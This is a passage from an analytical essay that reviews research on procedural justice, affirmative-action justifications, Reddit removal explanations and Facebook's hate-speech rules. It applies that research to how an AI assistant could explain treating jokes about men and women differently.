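The trained officers treated people more fairly and made many fewer arrests, and crime on their streets fell by 14 percent relative to the other streets. Residents there were less likely to think the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But the trial found no significant difference in how procedurally fair or legitimate residents thought the police were. The National Policing Institute's *Enhancing Procedural Justice in Hot Spots Policing* (2022), a brief for general readers, has "Improved Community Views Towards Police" in its headline, but views improved only on harassment and force.

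The trial may have missed a real effect on legitimacy. The trained officers did only about half to three-fifths of the policing on their streets, and many of the residents surveyed may never have met one. In Houston, the pandemic forced the researchers to survey by telephone, and they reached only 109 people afterwards. They had designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.2 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one.

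A chatbot's user, by contrast, reads the whole explanation. That removes one way the process can fail, but the user still has to notice that the treatment was fair and then think better of the company behind the chatbot. The evidence is stronger that a good explanation makes a single decision seem fairer, because several of the workplace studies assigned explanations at random. Those studies don't show that good explanations will make people accept a developer's right to set the rules.

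Even a proven effect wouldn't settle what an assistant ought to do. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that tactics that help the police gain compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work. A gracious explanation could make users content with an unjustified double standard, and they would then stop reporting a fault that the developer ought to fix.

### People's judgments of algorithms

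Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about decisions by AI. In the 2025 study of hiring and bail algorithms, mentioning injustice in hiring lowered only the rating of the procedure, while mentioning it in bail decisions lowered all three ratings. People can apparently tell the kinds of fairness apart when they judge a machine, but they don't always do so, as one would expect given that the kinds overlap.

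The 2026 study of a system's accuracy for two racial groups let participants compare outcomes directly, but people tend to rely on how a decision was made when they can't easily compare outcomes. A similar study of chatbots could vary both whether the assistant gives a reason and whether participants see the jokes about men. If van den Bos and colleagues' finding carries over, a reason that doesn't mention the difference in treatment should help people who see only the refusal much more than people who see both answers.

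### What an assistant can offer inside a chat

Reasons are the easiest element to provide. For this user, they have to be true and explain why the assistant treated one group differently from another. According to the workplace research, they should also be specific. The user can dispute a reason like "I left out jokes about women being too emotional to lead, because you said these were for a work dinner." "I aim to be respectful to everyone" is closer to the polite, empty messages that did worse than no message at all.

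Respecting the user mostly means not assuming bad motives. Someone who asks why the assistant treated two groups differently may be testing it, offended, or just after the jokes, and the assistant can answer without guessing which. It can also say that the comparison is reasonable.

Voice is harder for an assistant to offer, because Thibaut and Walker meant a chance to influence the decision, which takes more than patient listening. The Leiden Psychology Blog's *Perceptions of pseudovoice* uses the example of Dutch referendums that the government could ignore, and calls this kind of invitation to give an opinion "mostly ineffective". A user can properly change an assistant's answer with details such as who the jokes are for and what they should avoid, but not by arguing against a developer's rule that the assistant must follow. The assistant should therefore ask about the occasion only if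 the answer could make a difference, and it should say when a rule is fixed.

An assistant can show neutrality by applying one test to both requests in front of the user:

> I wrote jokes about men and refused to write any about women, but the reason I gave applies to both. For either, I'd rule out jokes that call a whole sex stupid or unfit for a job. Two of the jokes about men do that, so I shouldn't have written them. Most jokes about women wouldn't, and I can write ten that don't. If they're for a particular event, knowing which one might change what I'd leave out.

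This offers consistency and correctability within one conversation, but the user can't verify that the assistant applies the same test to anyone else. The assistant also can't provide an independent review. In the chat, a user who thinks the test itself is biased can only complain to the model that made the decision, whereas an employee can complain to their manager's boss and some social media platforms let people appeal.

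## Experiments on justifying group-based policies to people outside the favoured group

Employers and universities were explaining why they treat groups differently long before chatbots had to. Affirmative action policies give extra help to groups such as women and racial minorities. Organisations that adopt these policies have to justify them to people who don't benefit, and often cite past or present discrimination. An assistant gives much the same reason when it tells a man that it won't joke about women because such jokes contribute to discrimination.

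### Whether a reason makes the policy seem fairer

Harrison, Kravitz and colleagues (2006), in *Understanding attitudes toward affirmative action programs in employment*, combined 35 years of research, covering at least 126 independent samples and 29,000 people. They examined what the policies involved, who was judging them, and how organisations presented them, including whether the organisations gave a justification. The results broadly fitted theories based on self-interest, fairness and racism, and suggested that organisations could reduce resistance by designing and communicating their policies better. Hideg and Wilson (2020), in *History backfires*, cite the meta-analysis as calling for more research on how justifications affect support.

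Knight and Hebl (2005), in *Affirmative Reaction*, compared types of reason directly. They gave 216 white students at Rice University a memo announcing an affirmative action plan for admissions. Each student's memo gave either no specific reasons, six benefits to minority students, six benefits to the reader, or three of each. The students then rated the plan from 1 to 7.

| Reasons in the memo | Beneficial | Fair | Would resist it |
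|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 3.58 | 3.01 |
| Benefits to minority students | 3.95 | 4.01 | 2.78 |
| Benefits to the reader | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.02 |
| Both | 3.75 | 3.52 | 2.98 |

Students thought the plan was more beneficial when the memo listed benefits to minorities, whether or not it also listed benefits to the reader. No type of reason reliably changed how fair they thought the plan was or how much they expected to resist it. With about 54 students for each type, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on perceived fairness.

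Knight and Hebl call the benefits to minorities a "compensation" justification, but the memo listed things like career contacts, role models and less stereotyping in admissions, and didn't mention past wrongs. The experiment therefore didn't test the claim that a group deserves protection because others have mistreated it.

The plan itself affected students' fairness ratings more than the reason for it. They rated extra recruiting of minority applicants at 4.26, admission in proportion to each group's qualified applicants at 3.63, and a rule that favoured minorities in a tie at 3.03. By analogy, an assistant might seem fairer if it wrote gentler jokes about women than if it better explained why it writes none.

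One student called affirmative action "an unfair system with a fair goal". A user could similarly agree that jokes about women do more damage and still think it unfair for the assistant to write only jokes about men.

Newer experiments in Britain also found that giving reasons did little to make such policies seem fair. In *Employee Reactions to Positive Action Policies in the United Kingdom*, Marcinko and Taylor asked people to imagine working for a company that was worried about having so few ethnic minority staff. Some read that the company would take "positive action", the legal British form of affirmative action, and others read that it would not. Positive action lowered the company's fairness score from 3.55 to 3.07 out of 5 among 77 people, and from 3.82 to 3.37 among 276.

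The larger experiment also varied whether a manager's email justified the decision by fairness, justified it by business performance or gave no reason. Marcinko and Taylor expected the business reason to soften the reaction, but the differences between the three versions could have been due to chance (p = 0.30). In a further analysis, positive action made people significantly more inclined to leave when the company gave the fairness reason or no reason, but not when it gave the business reason. This is weak evidence that the business reason helps, because the three effects didn't differ significantly.

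Giving a reason can even make a decision seem less fair. In *Why Didn't I Get The Job?*, Grubb, McMillan-Capehart and McDowell found that white people who didn't benefit from a hiring decision thought it fairest when the employer gave no justification, less fair when it cited diversity, and least fair when it cited affirmative action. Stanford Magazine's *Justification Experiment* (2012) describes a survey in which 21 percent of white respondents supported legally requiring large companies to give a certain number of jobs to Black people. Among those who were also told that Black people were underrepresented in the company, 22 percent did.

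These results are less encouraging than the general workplace research, in which adequate explanations made unwelcome decisions seem fairer. This is probably because people object to different things in the two cases. An employee who misses a pay rise may suspect that the boss was careless or spiteful, and a good explanation can remove that suspicion. Someone who objects to affirmative action often already knows why the organisation adopted it, and hearing the reason only confirms that the organisation took group membership into account. A user who believes in formal equality would react the same way to an explanation based on harm.

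### Reminders of past injustice

Hideg and Wilson tested whether citing history helps justify group-based policies. In their first study, 115 Canadian business students read about either injustice to women or general living conditions at the start of the 20th century. The students then said how much they thought discrimination against women still existed, and rated a policy to promote the hiring of women. In the second study, on American affirmative action, past injustice was the policy's stated rationale.

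Across four studies, reminders of past injustice made men less supportive of the policy but didn't change women's support. Hideg and Wilson explain this by social identity, the part of people's self-image that comes from the groups they belong to. A man who reads about what men did to women may feel that it reflects badly on him, though he had no part in it. Since the history is hard to deny, he can instead deny that anything similar still happens, which makes the policy look unnecessary. In the data, men's greater denial of current discrimination accounted for their lower support.

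The first study included only 47 men, but the later ones were larger. In the third, the reaction was weaker when participants also read about progress in women's rights, which suggests a remedy.

The assistant's sample reason refers to discrimination that women "still face". That may be safer than bringing up what men did a century ago, which the assistant has little reason to mention to a user who wants ten jokes. But men in these studies became more inclined to deny that women still face discrimination. An assistant could say that matters have improved and that a problem remains, if it believes both.

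### Discrimination that people can see

Citing discrimination sometimes raises support for group-based policies. *Meritocracy and opposition to affirmative action* found that people who care about merit were willing to make concessions to affirmative action when the researchers led them to perceive discrimination. They may see such a policy as a correction rather than a departure from merit once they believe the existing process is biased.

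*The merit of meritocracy* shows who is open to this argument. Among participants who only weakly held beliefs that justify existing inequalities, those who cared most about merit were the most opposed to hiring practices that seemed to violate it, and the most supportive of practices that seemed to restore it. Participants who strongly held such beliefs supported the status quo no matter how much they cared about merit.

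So a principled objection to unequal treatment needn't make someone unreachable. A user who wants everybody treated alike might accept extra care over jokes about women if the assistant could show that the two sets of jokes would land on unequal ground. "Women face discrimination" is too general to show that. If the user has mentioned that colleagues at the company dinner already interrupt the only woman manager and question her competence, the assistant can point to something specific that the user knows to be true:

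> You said people already question her competence in meetings. Jokes about women being bad managers would add to that, and nothing you've told me suggests the men have the same problem.

The assistant has no comparable evidence for mild jokes about women in general. Experiments haven't established that such jokes do more harm than matching jokes about men, and if the assistant confidently claims they do, the user may ask for proof.

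### Seeing one group's gain as another's loss

People who see a situation as zero-sum believe that one side's gain is the other's loss. In 2011 the psychologists Michael Norton and Samuel Sommers reported that white Americans saw racism this way. White participants rated bias against Black people as falling from the 1950s to the 2000s while bias against white people rose, until they rated bias against white people as the greater of the two.

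The second part of this finding, that white Americans think they are now the main victims, has not held up well. Zigerell (2021), in *Perceived Discrimination against Black Americans and White Americans*, points out that participants rated discrimination against one group decade by decade and then did the same for the other, so they may have compared each rating with the one for the previous decade instead of the one for the other group. Zigerell analysed three surveys that asked only about the present. The table gives the percentages of white Americans who held each view.

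| Survey | More discrimination against Black people | Equal | More against white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, 3,260 people | 54 | 37 | 10 |
| 2016, 2,530 people | 66 | 27 | 7 |
| 2017, 359 people | 43 | 42 | 12 |

The zero-sum belief itself has lasted better. In data collected nearly a decade after the original study, white liberals, moderates and conservatives all saw racism as zero-sum, but only the conservatives thought white people were losing.

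The middle column may matter more to an assistant than the right-hand one, because a user who thinks that the sexes suffer equally from discrimination can reject the harm reason without thinking that men are the main victims. People's answers also depend on the institution. In the 2016 survey, only 1 percent of white Americans said that the police treat Black people better than white people, but 23 percent said so of the federal government. A user might likewise accept that women face more discrimination in general and still suspect a particular software company of favouring them.

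People can also see a loss where there is hardly any. The psychologists Derek Brown and Drew Jacoby-Senghor have argued that advantaged groups misread policies as harmful to them even when they lose nothing. In *Diversity Initiatives and White Americans' Perceptions of Racial Victimhood*, Kaiser, Dover and colleagues (2021) found that white Americans saw diversity initiatives as harming their racial group. They found little evidence that this perception weakened when promotions were plentiful, when white employees were clearly ahead in the organisation, or when the rejected white candidate was less qualified than the Black one.

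Whether people see a policy as a loss may depend on how its result is described. Stanford GSB's *Brian S. Lowery* describes an experiment in which some participants read that a mild recruitment policy had cut the white share of a workforce from 90 to 82 percent, while others read that it had raised the Black share from 5 to 13 percent. Lowery, a social psychologist, argues that white people's opposition to affirmative action comes partly from concern for their own group, separately from any hostility to minorities. If so, "I protect women from this kind of joke" and "I allow this kind of joke about men" could get different reactions, although they describe the same policy. An honest assistant can't just choose the description that sounds better, because the user has seen both halves of the policy.

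Some people are more open to the idea that everyone can gain. Dolan (2025), in *New research identifies two belief systems that shape reactions to diversity initiatives*, reports that psychologists now treat zero-sum and "win-win" beliefs about these initiatives as distinct. An assistant can appeal to win-win beliefs when everyone does gain, for instance by saying that jokes about the company's terrible coffee will amuse the whole table, while jokes about women will put some people off.

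### Feeling threatened by the message

A 2016 article by Dover, Major and Kaiser concludes, as its title states, that organisations' pro-diversity messages threaten members of high-status groups. In two of its experiments, according to a student's summary (Holmes, 2021, *Annotation 3*), white and minority participants saw recruitment material that was either pro-diversity or neutral and then completed a survey. If that conclusion is right, a man could feel uneasy about an assistant that announces its concern for women, even before it has refused him anything.

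Not every finding about threat is reliable. One study reported that white readers who thought the existing ranking of groups was fair felt more discriminated against after reading an article about racial progress. PsyPost's *Study on racial progress and perceptions of anti-white bias fails to replicate* (2018) reports that Jarret Crawford's students repeated the study and didn't find the effect. They had chosen it partly because its samples were small for the complicated patterns it tested and its p-values were all close to 0.05. Several experiments in this field have one or both of these weaknesses.

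### Pressure and choice

Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht (2011), in *Ironic effects of anti-prejudice messages*, tested whether telling people not to be prejudiced makes them more prejudiced. They distinguish controlling messages, which rely on pressure such as social disapproval or guilt, from autonomy-supporting messages, which explain why the goal is worthwhile and leave people to adopt it themselves.

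In the first experiment, 103 non-Black students in Toronto read one of two brochures or only a definition of prejudice. One brochure urged them to combat prejudice and comply with social norms, and the other emphasised choice and the value of being unprejudiced. The students then answered a questionnaire about attitudes to Black people. Compared with those who read only the definition, students who read the brochure urging compliance scored as more prejudiced, and those who read the brochure emphasising choice scored as less prejudiced.

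The second experiment, with 109 students, used a subtler method. One group said whether they agreed with controlling statements such as "Prejudiced people are not well liked", and another did the same with autonomy-supporting statements such as "I value diversity". Both groups then wrote a few sentences in the same vein. A third group answered neutral questions. Average prejudice was 4.43 after the controlling statements, 4.04 after the neutral questions and 3.71 after the autonomy-supporting statements. The groups ranked in the same order on a test of automatic associations based on reaction times.

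Legault and colleagues suggest that pressure provokes reactance, an urge to defy whoever seems to be restricting one's freedom. That fits their finding that the controlling brochure raised students' prejudice without changing their reported motives for avoiding it. The brochure therefore doesn't seem to have worked by weakening those motives.

These two experiments are weak evidence that pressure backfires, though it may well do so. They had about 35 students in each condition, all from one campus, and measured attitudes within minutes. The controlling brochure's harmful effect was only moderately clear (p < 0.04), and much less clear than the other brochure's benefit. There seems to be no published direct replication. The researchers measured prejudice but did not measure whether students thought the message was fair or accepted a refusal.

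The distinction is still useful for wording a harm reason. A controlling version in the running example might be:

> Jokes about women may feed discrimination that men mostly don't face. You shouldn't be asking for them, and most people would think less of you if they knew. I won't write them.

An autonomy-supporting version makes the same claim and still refuses:

> Jokes about women may feed discrimination that men mostly don't face. I'd rather not add to that, so I won't write them. You may weigh it differently. If it matters to you too, I can suggest a few subjects that avoid the problem, and you can pick one.

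The controlling version is especially weak after the assistant has written ten jokes about men, because the assistant is scolding the user for wanting something it has just supplied. The other version can leave the user free to disagree and to choose another subject, but the user hasn't chosen the refusal, so the assistant shouldn't pretend otherwise with a phrase like "it's completely up to you".

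### How members of protected groups react

The person who asks for jokes about women may be a woman. She may want them for a hen party or a stand-up routine, and may find it patronising for a chatbot to protect her from them. None of these studies tested that reaction, but several examined how members of protected groups respond to efforts on their behalf.

Diversity efforts can make people doubt that others are judging them on their merits. Dover, Major and Kaiser (2020), in *Cardiovascular, behavioral, and psychological responses to organizational prodiversity messages among racial/ethnic minorities*, found that a pro-diversity message did not affect minority candidates' performance or physical stress during an interview. After receiving feedback, however, candidates who had seen the message were more likely to attribute the feedback to illegitimate factors, and rated themselves as less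 competent or deserving. *Black applicants' reactions to affirmative action plans* (2005) found that applicants' interest in a job depended partly on whether they expected the plan to stigmatise them. The employer's framing of the plan affected only how much they expected it to remedy past injustice.

*Diversity messages may backfire when companies focus on diversity's benefits* (2022) reports that when companies justified diversity by its effect on profits, members of the groups they hoped to attract, such as women in science and Black students, expected those companies to judge them by their identity. An assistant that said it avoids jokes about women because they look bad for its developer would also be appealing to a company's interests, and few women would appreciate that reason even if it were true.

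Group membership doesn't determine how someone will react. Oberlin, Toma and Dover (2026), in *Diverging Impacts of Organizational DEI Practices*, emphasise that people's reactions to diversity practices depend on whether they feel disadvantaged as well as whether they are. A man who thinks men are treated worse may find the explanation about harm insulting, while another man may find it obvious. Some women will welcome the assistant's caution, and others will object that it treats them as fragile.

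An assistant can reduce the risk by describing the harm as an effect of the jokes rather than a weakness of women. "These jokes make it easier for people to excuse treating her unfairly" blames those people, while "women might be hurt by this" suggests that women can't take a joke. The assistant should also consider what a woman tells it about the occasion. If she says that the bride has asked for jokes about women's driving, refusing for the bride's sake makes little sense.

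### From jobs to jokes

Self-interest is one of the things that shape attitudes to affirmative action. A job or a university place can change someone's life, and giving it to one person usually means denying it to another. Opposition based on self-interest should be much weaker when an assistant refuses to write jokes, because jokes are unlimited and less is at stake. Reactance may be weaker too, because a refusal restricts users very little if they can quickly get the same jokes elsewhere.

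The difference in stakes is smaller than it looks, though, because hardly anyone in these experiments stood to lose anything. Knight and Hebl's students already had their university places, and Marcinko and Taylor's participants imagined working for a company that doesn't exist. They still rated policies as less fair when group membership counted for more. Kaiser and colleagues' finding about plentiful promotions also suggests that people object to more than scarcity. People who dislike the principle will probably dislike it in a joke too, though they may not care enough to complain.

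Most of these experiments concerned race. Bartlett (2019), in *Affirmative Action and Social Discord*, notes that American courts have worried less about resentment over affirmative action for women, and argues that race is the more threatening category for psychological reasons. Users may therefore object less strongly to extra care over jokes about women than these findings suggest. The findings are probably a better guide to how users would react to extra care over jokes about ethnic groups.

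The people in these studies also learned that an organisation would help someone else. In the joke example, the user has seen the assistant mock men and then decline to mock women, and a man may feel that both decisions treat him badly. Affirmative action has no real equivalent, since an employer that recruits more women doesn't also mock its male staff.

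## What removal notices and appeals on social media platforms show

Social media companies were answering complaints about double standards long before chatbots became popular. Facebook has given three answers. At first it applied one rule to every group. Then it put less effort into finding attacks on groups it thought were less harmed by them, and later it allowed more insults overall.

### One rule for every group

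In June 2017 Facebook explained its hate speech rule to the public in *Hard Questions* (Allan, 2017). The company said it removed direct attacks on people for "protected characteristics" such as race, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Allan gives the example of slang words that Russians and Ukrainians have long had for each other. After conflict began in 2014, people in both countries reported the other side's word as hate speech. Facebook started removing both words, which at first displeased both sides.

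The same month, *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) described internal training documents. One slide listed female drivers, Black children and white men, and gave white men as the one group the rule protected. Facebook fully protected a group only if every trait that defined it was a protected characteristic, and age and driving were not. A user could therefore say things about female drivers that Facebook would have deleted if they had been about women.

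Under this rule, Facebook left up a US congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims because it targeted only some Muslims. It disabled the activist Didi Delgado's account for a week after she wrote that all white people are racist. The law professor Danielle Citron objected that such rules "protect the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, replied that global rules don't always lead to perfect outcomes.

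Facebook usually didn't tell people whose posts it removed which rule they had broken, and they generally couldn't appeal. Leslie Mac, an activist, got her account back after TechCrunch wrote about her. "If you get publicity, they clean it right up," Mac said.

Facebook also removed posts by women who wrote "men are scum" or even "all men are ugly". According to The Root's *Back on Their Bullshit*, the company's reason was that "men are scum" attacks a protected group. In *Men Are Scum*, Nurik (2019) interviewed women whom Facebook had censored for such posts, and describes moderation as often unclear, subjective and discriminatory. The women objected to Facebook treating insults to men like insults to women, which is the reverse of the joke user's complaint.

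Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave employees a fuller answer in July 2019. Newton (2019) published it from leaked audio in *Why you can't say 'men are trash' on Facebook*. Zuckerberg first asked employees to imagine the sentence "Muslims are trash" instead of "men are trash". He then considered a separate policy for historically oppressed groups but rejected it as unworkable, because which groups are disadvantaged varies between countries and 30,000 people had to apply the rules consistently.

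Evidence that insults to men do less harm than insults to women wouldn't refute Zuckerberg's argument, because he didn't say they were equally harmful. Only part of his argument applies to an AI assistant, which also serves many countries but doesn't need rules simple enough for 30,000 reviewers.

Zuckerberg added that most public controversies came from reviewers' mistakes rather than from the policy. Such mistakes can easily look like a double standard, as can chance differences in a chatbot's answers.

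### The alternatives Facebook rejected

Facebook's published notes (2019) show that it had reconsidered the rule only months earlier, at a January policy meeting about whether to treat gender differently from other characteristics. The company's research had found that people considered "boys are gross" less severe than "the trans community is gross", although both broke the rule.

Facebook sorted attacks into tiers. Tier 1 included violent and dehumanising speech, such as "men are trash", while Tiers 2 and 3 included statements of inferiority, expressions of disgust and calls for exclusion. One option was to protect people from only Tier 1 attacks on their gender. But in the posts that staff examined, men received more of the Tier 1 attacks and women received more of the Tier 2 and 3 attacks. Although the rule would not have mentioned men or women, Facebook would have removed more attacks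 on men than on women.

An assistant could have the same problem. If it refused jokes that compare people to animals but wrote jokes that call people incompetent, it might refuse "men are pigs" and write "women can't do maths". Its rule would be neutral, but women would get less protection because people tend to insult the sexes in different ways.

Some of the outside experts Facebook consulted supported the existing rule, some wanted more protection for women than for men, and others wanted less protection for everybody. Many women's groups supported the existing rule because they expected separate protections for women to cause a backlash. People who had criticised the removal of "men are trash" did want different treatment for the sexes, but according to the notes, many were more upset by inconsistent enforcement than by where Facebook drew the line. This is Facebook's own summary of its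 critics, and it suits the decision the company made. ProPublica did find enforcement problems, though. Facebook was locking some civil rights and women's rights activists out of their accounts while pages run by listed hate groups carried verification marks.

Facebook kept the neutral rule but added an exception that month. According to a passage Willison (2019) quotes, moderators had to take a recent break-up into account when someone expressed hatred of a gender. "I hate all men" still broke the rule, but "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men" did not. The exception depends on the writer's situation and doesn't require anyone to rank the sexes.

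### Lower priority for attacks on white people and men

In late 2020 Facebook began to treat groups differently in practice. It scored types of attack by perceived harm, according to *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020). Its software would now prioritize removing "Gay people are disgusting" over "Men are pigs". It also stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. *Facebook changing 'race-blind' hate speech policy* (Inquirer Technology, 2020) gives "Men are dumb" as an example of what the old system removed.

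Facebook still classed these comments as hate speech, and users could still report them. The written rule treated all groups alike, but Facebook enforced it differently for different groups, based on harm. Someone who read only the rule would not have known this. Engineers announced the change to a small group inside the company in October, and the public learned of it in December from leaked documents.

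Facebook spokeswoman Sally Aldous then gave a reason based on harm, saying that hate speech against underrepresented groups "can be the most harmful". This is a contrastive explanation, because it names a difference between the two kinds of comment. Aldous said the company had relied on extensive research, including focus groups on what people perceive as most harmful. Focus groups can show how harmful people believe a comment is, but not how much harm it does.

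Facebook had a second reason for the change that was easier to prove. Its software often deleted posts in which Black users described discrimination, because such posts tend to criticise white people. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the three derogatory terms it removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". Some Black users had started writing "wipipo" for "white people" to avoid deletion. Facebook could have defended part of the change by saying its software too often misjudged comments about white people, without claiming that any group deserved more protection.

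Arisha Hatch, of the civil rights group Color of Change, said the group had been demanding the new approach for years because it took "power and historical dynamics into account". Some Black users said their posts were still disappearing, and more often than before. Giant Freakin Robot's *Facebook Rolls Out A New Hate Speech Detection System* quotes the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro's response that "some racists are more equal than others." Hatch and Shapiro agreed about what Facebook was doing, but the reason based on harm pleased Hatch, who already accepted antisubordination, and offended Shapiro, who didn't, much as affirmative action research would predict.

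### Looser rules from 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta rewrote the rule and renamed it from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025) compared the two versions in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*. Meta now explicitly allows users to call others mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. According to Fortune (2025), Meta says it allows this because of political and religious discourse about these subjects and because people commonly use words like "weird" non-seriously. Meta still bans Holocaust denial, blackface and some slurs.

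Meta also omitted its public statement about harm from the new version. In the version in force in December 2024, Meta justified the ban by saying that hate speech creates intimidation and exclusion and may promote offline violence.

The permission to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation is formally neutral, since it also covers heterosexuals. But people make that accusation against gay and transgender people far more often, so the permission mostly affects them. Meta also gave gender and sexual orientation less protection than race or religion in this respect. It explained that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. The digital rights group EFF replied that Meta was applying this standard selectively, allowing more speech against LGBTQ people in particular. That is also a complaint of inconsistency,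 and Meta's general point about political debate doesn't address it.

The new policy text still includes a version of the break-up exception. According to the passage EFF quotes, people sometimes "curse at a gender in the context of a romantic break-up".

The free speech group FIRE welcomed Meta's changes, which it said matched its own proposals. But a presenter on the conservative network The Blaze asked, "Are we just supposed to forget the past?" In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for not saying publicly whether it had first examined their effect on human rights. When a company has already changed its explanation, even people who like the new policy may doubt the reason it gives.

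Evidence about the effects is disputed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that Meta denies its changes caused a rise in antisemitic content. Meta also began relying more on user reports and less on searching for violations itself, so even a real increase wouldn't show how much the wording of the rule mattered.

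None of Facebook's explanations ended the dispute. Its history can't show which of them worked best, because the rule, its enforcement and American politics changed at the same time as the explanations.

### How people respond to removal explanations

Researchers know more about explanations for single removals. Most of this work uses Reddit, where volunteer moderators set many of the rules for their own communities. Some moderators explain why they removed a post and others remove it without telling anyone, so researchers can compare the two.

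Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. About 40 percent said they had received an explanation. These users were more likely to think the removal was fair (a standardised coefficient of 0.384, where 0 means no relationship) and slightly more likely to consider posting in the community again (0.088). Among people who got an explanation, those who learned something from it thought the removal was fairer (0.200). It made no reliable difference whether they thought a person or a bot had written the explanation, or whether it came as a public comment or a private message.

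These figures are correlations. Moderators may explain the removals that are easiest to justify, and people who accept a decision may remember its explanation as more informative. More information also doesn't always help. Users thought removals were fairer in communities that had written rules, but those who had read the rules before posting thought their own removal was less fair. Someone who has read the rules and tried to follow them has more reason to feel wronged.

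In the written answers, 37 percent of people said it was unclear why moderators had removed their post, while 18 percent accepted the removal as appropriate. Many objected that they had seen similar posts in the same community. This is the same question the joke user asked, and naming only the broken rule wouldn't have answered it, because the rule should have applied to the other posts too. The survey didn't test explanations that compared the posts.

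Other studies measured what people did next. Jhaver and two colleagues linked explanations to later posts and removals in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. *Transparency in moderation really matters* quotes their conclusion that explanations often teach people a community's norms. The University of Florida describes a study of about 10,000 users in 40 communities, in which people broke fewer rules after a removal and their later posts earned more upvotes. Both effects were stronger when people received an explanation or guidelines. People also seemed to learn from seeing moderators remove other users' posts. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts from two large communities and found that people who saw explanations addressed to others became more active than similar users who hadn't.

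The largest study complicates this picture. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They estimated how likely it was that each person had withdrawn from posting, and how likely that the person was still breaking rules at an unusual rate. Someone whose posting fell by about 84 percent got a score of 0.5 for withdrawal. The researchers then defined compliance as the absence of both reactions:

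compliance = (1 − withdrawal) × (1 − resistance)

A person who scored 0.2 for withdrawal and 0.1 for resistance would therefore score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for compliance.

People complied most and withdrew least after removals by bots, and withdrew most after removals by an anonymous account shared by a team of moderators. Resistance hardly differed, because most people never had another post removed, regardless of who moderated them. The researchers conclude that having a human moderator isn't automatically an advantage. But bots probably handle more of the simple cases, such as a missing tag in a title, and people may mind those removals less.

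Longer explanations and direct personal address reduced resistance to routine removals but could increase it after serious violations. In those cases, messages that appealed to the good of the community or showed emotion worked better. The team tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstance, and only 33 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. A request for mild jokes is closer to a routine case, so a somewhat longer explanation seems unlikely to do harm.

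The study's formula also counts people as compliant when they disagree with a rule but avoid further removals. For example, a person who writes "wipipo" to get past a filter keeps posting and loses no more posts. Similarly, a chatbot user who rewords a refused request until it works would look content in the developer's records.

### Appeals and the people who decide them

In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues compared several ways of appealing an algorithm's moderation decision with having no appeal. None of the designs made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. If having a voice matters, the chance to respond should have made the decision seem fairer, but people may reasonably doubt that a form will change anything. Appeals can still correct mistakes without improving anyone's opinion of the process.

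Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested whether the perceived legitimacy of a moderation decision depends on who makes it. They showed American Facebook users real posts, each with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up. They attributed the decisions to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Each participant saw all four kinds of decision-maker and rated the legitimacy of each.

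Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although earlier work had suggested that juries would do best because they are independent and represent ordinary users. Their ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it. The researchers assigned the outcomes at random, so this is better evidence than a survey of people who had lost their own posts, but the participants were only judging decisions about other people's posts.

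This means that a better process can do only a limited amount to satisfy a user who thinks the assistant's answer is wrong. Some of Pan's participants also commented that they would accept an algorithm's decisions under conditions such as human oversight. A developer could meet that condition by having people review a sample of disputed refusals, but the review would affect users' opinions only if the developer told them about it.

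Tom Tyler, Matt Katsaros and colleagues applied procedural justice theory to Facebook users who had broken the platform's rules. Those who felt that the company had treated them fairly were less likely to break the rules again. This doesn't establish that fair treatment caused the better behaviour, because people who respect the rules may also be more likely to find their enforcement fair. The study also covers only people who broke rules, and a user who asks an AI assistant for jokes about women usually hasn't broken any.

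One case about men and women shows why independent review matters for more than perceptions. Meta removed two Instagram posts by the same user, one of which stated, "Men murder, rape and abuse women mentally and physically". Meta accepted that removing this post was an error only after the Oversight Board had selected the case. It stood by its removal of the other post, which a human reviewer had upheld in an internal appeal. The Board then found that neither post broke the hate speech rule.

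### What EU law requires

In the European Union, platforms no longer have a free choice about whether to explain a removal. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online services since February 2024, sets out three stages:

1. The service must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. This has to describe the facts behind the decision, name the law or rule that the post broke and say why it broke it, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the decision.
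2. The user can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, so the platform can't leave it entirely to software.
3. The user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement. The user can also go to court.

The smallest companies are exempt from the second and third stages.

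Under these duties, someone in Leslie Mac's position would not need a newspaper's help to get an answer. But a statement of reasons can be legally adequate if it explains why the post broke the rule, without explaining why a similar post about another group is still up. The user can raise that comparison in a complaint.

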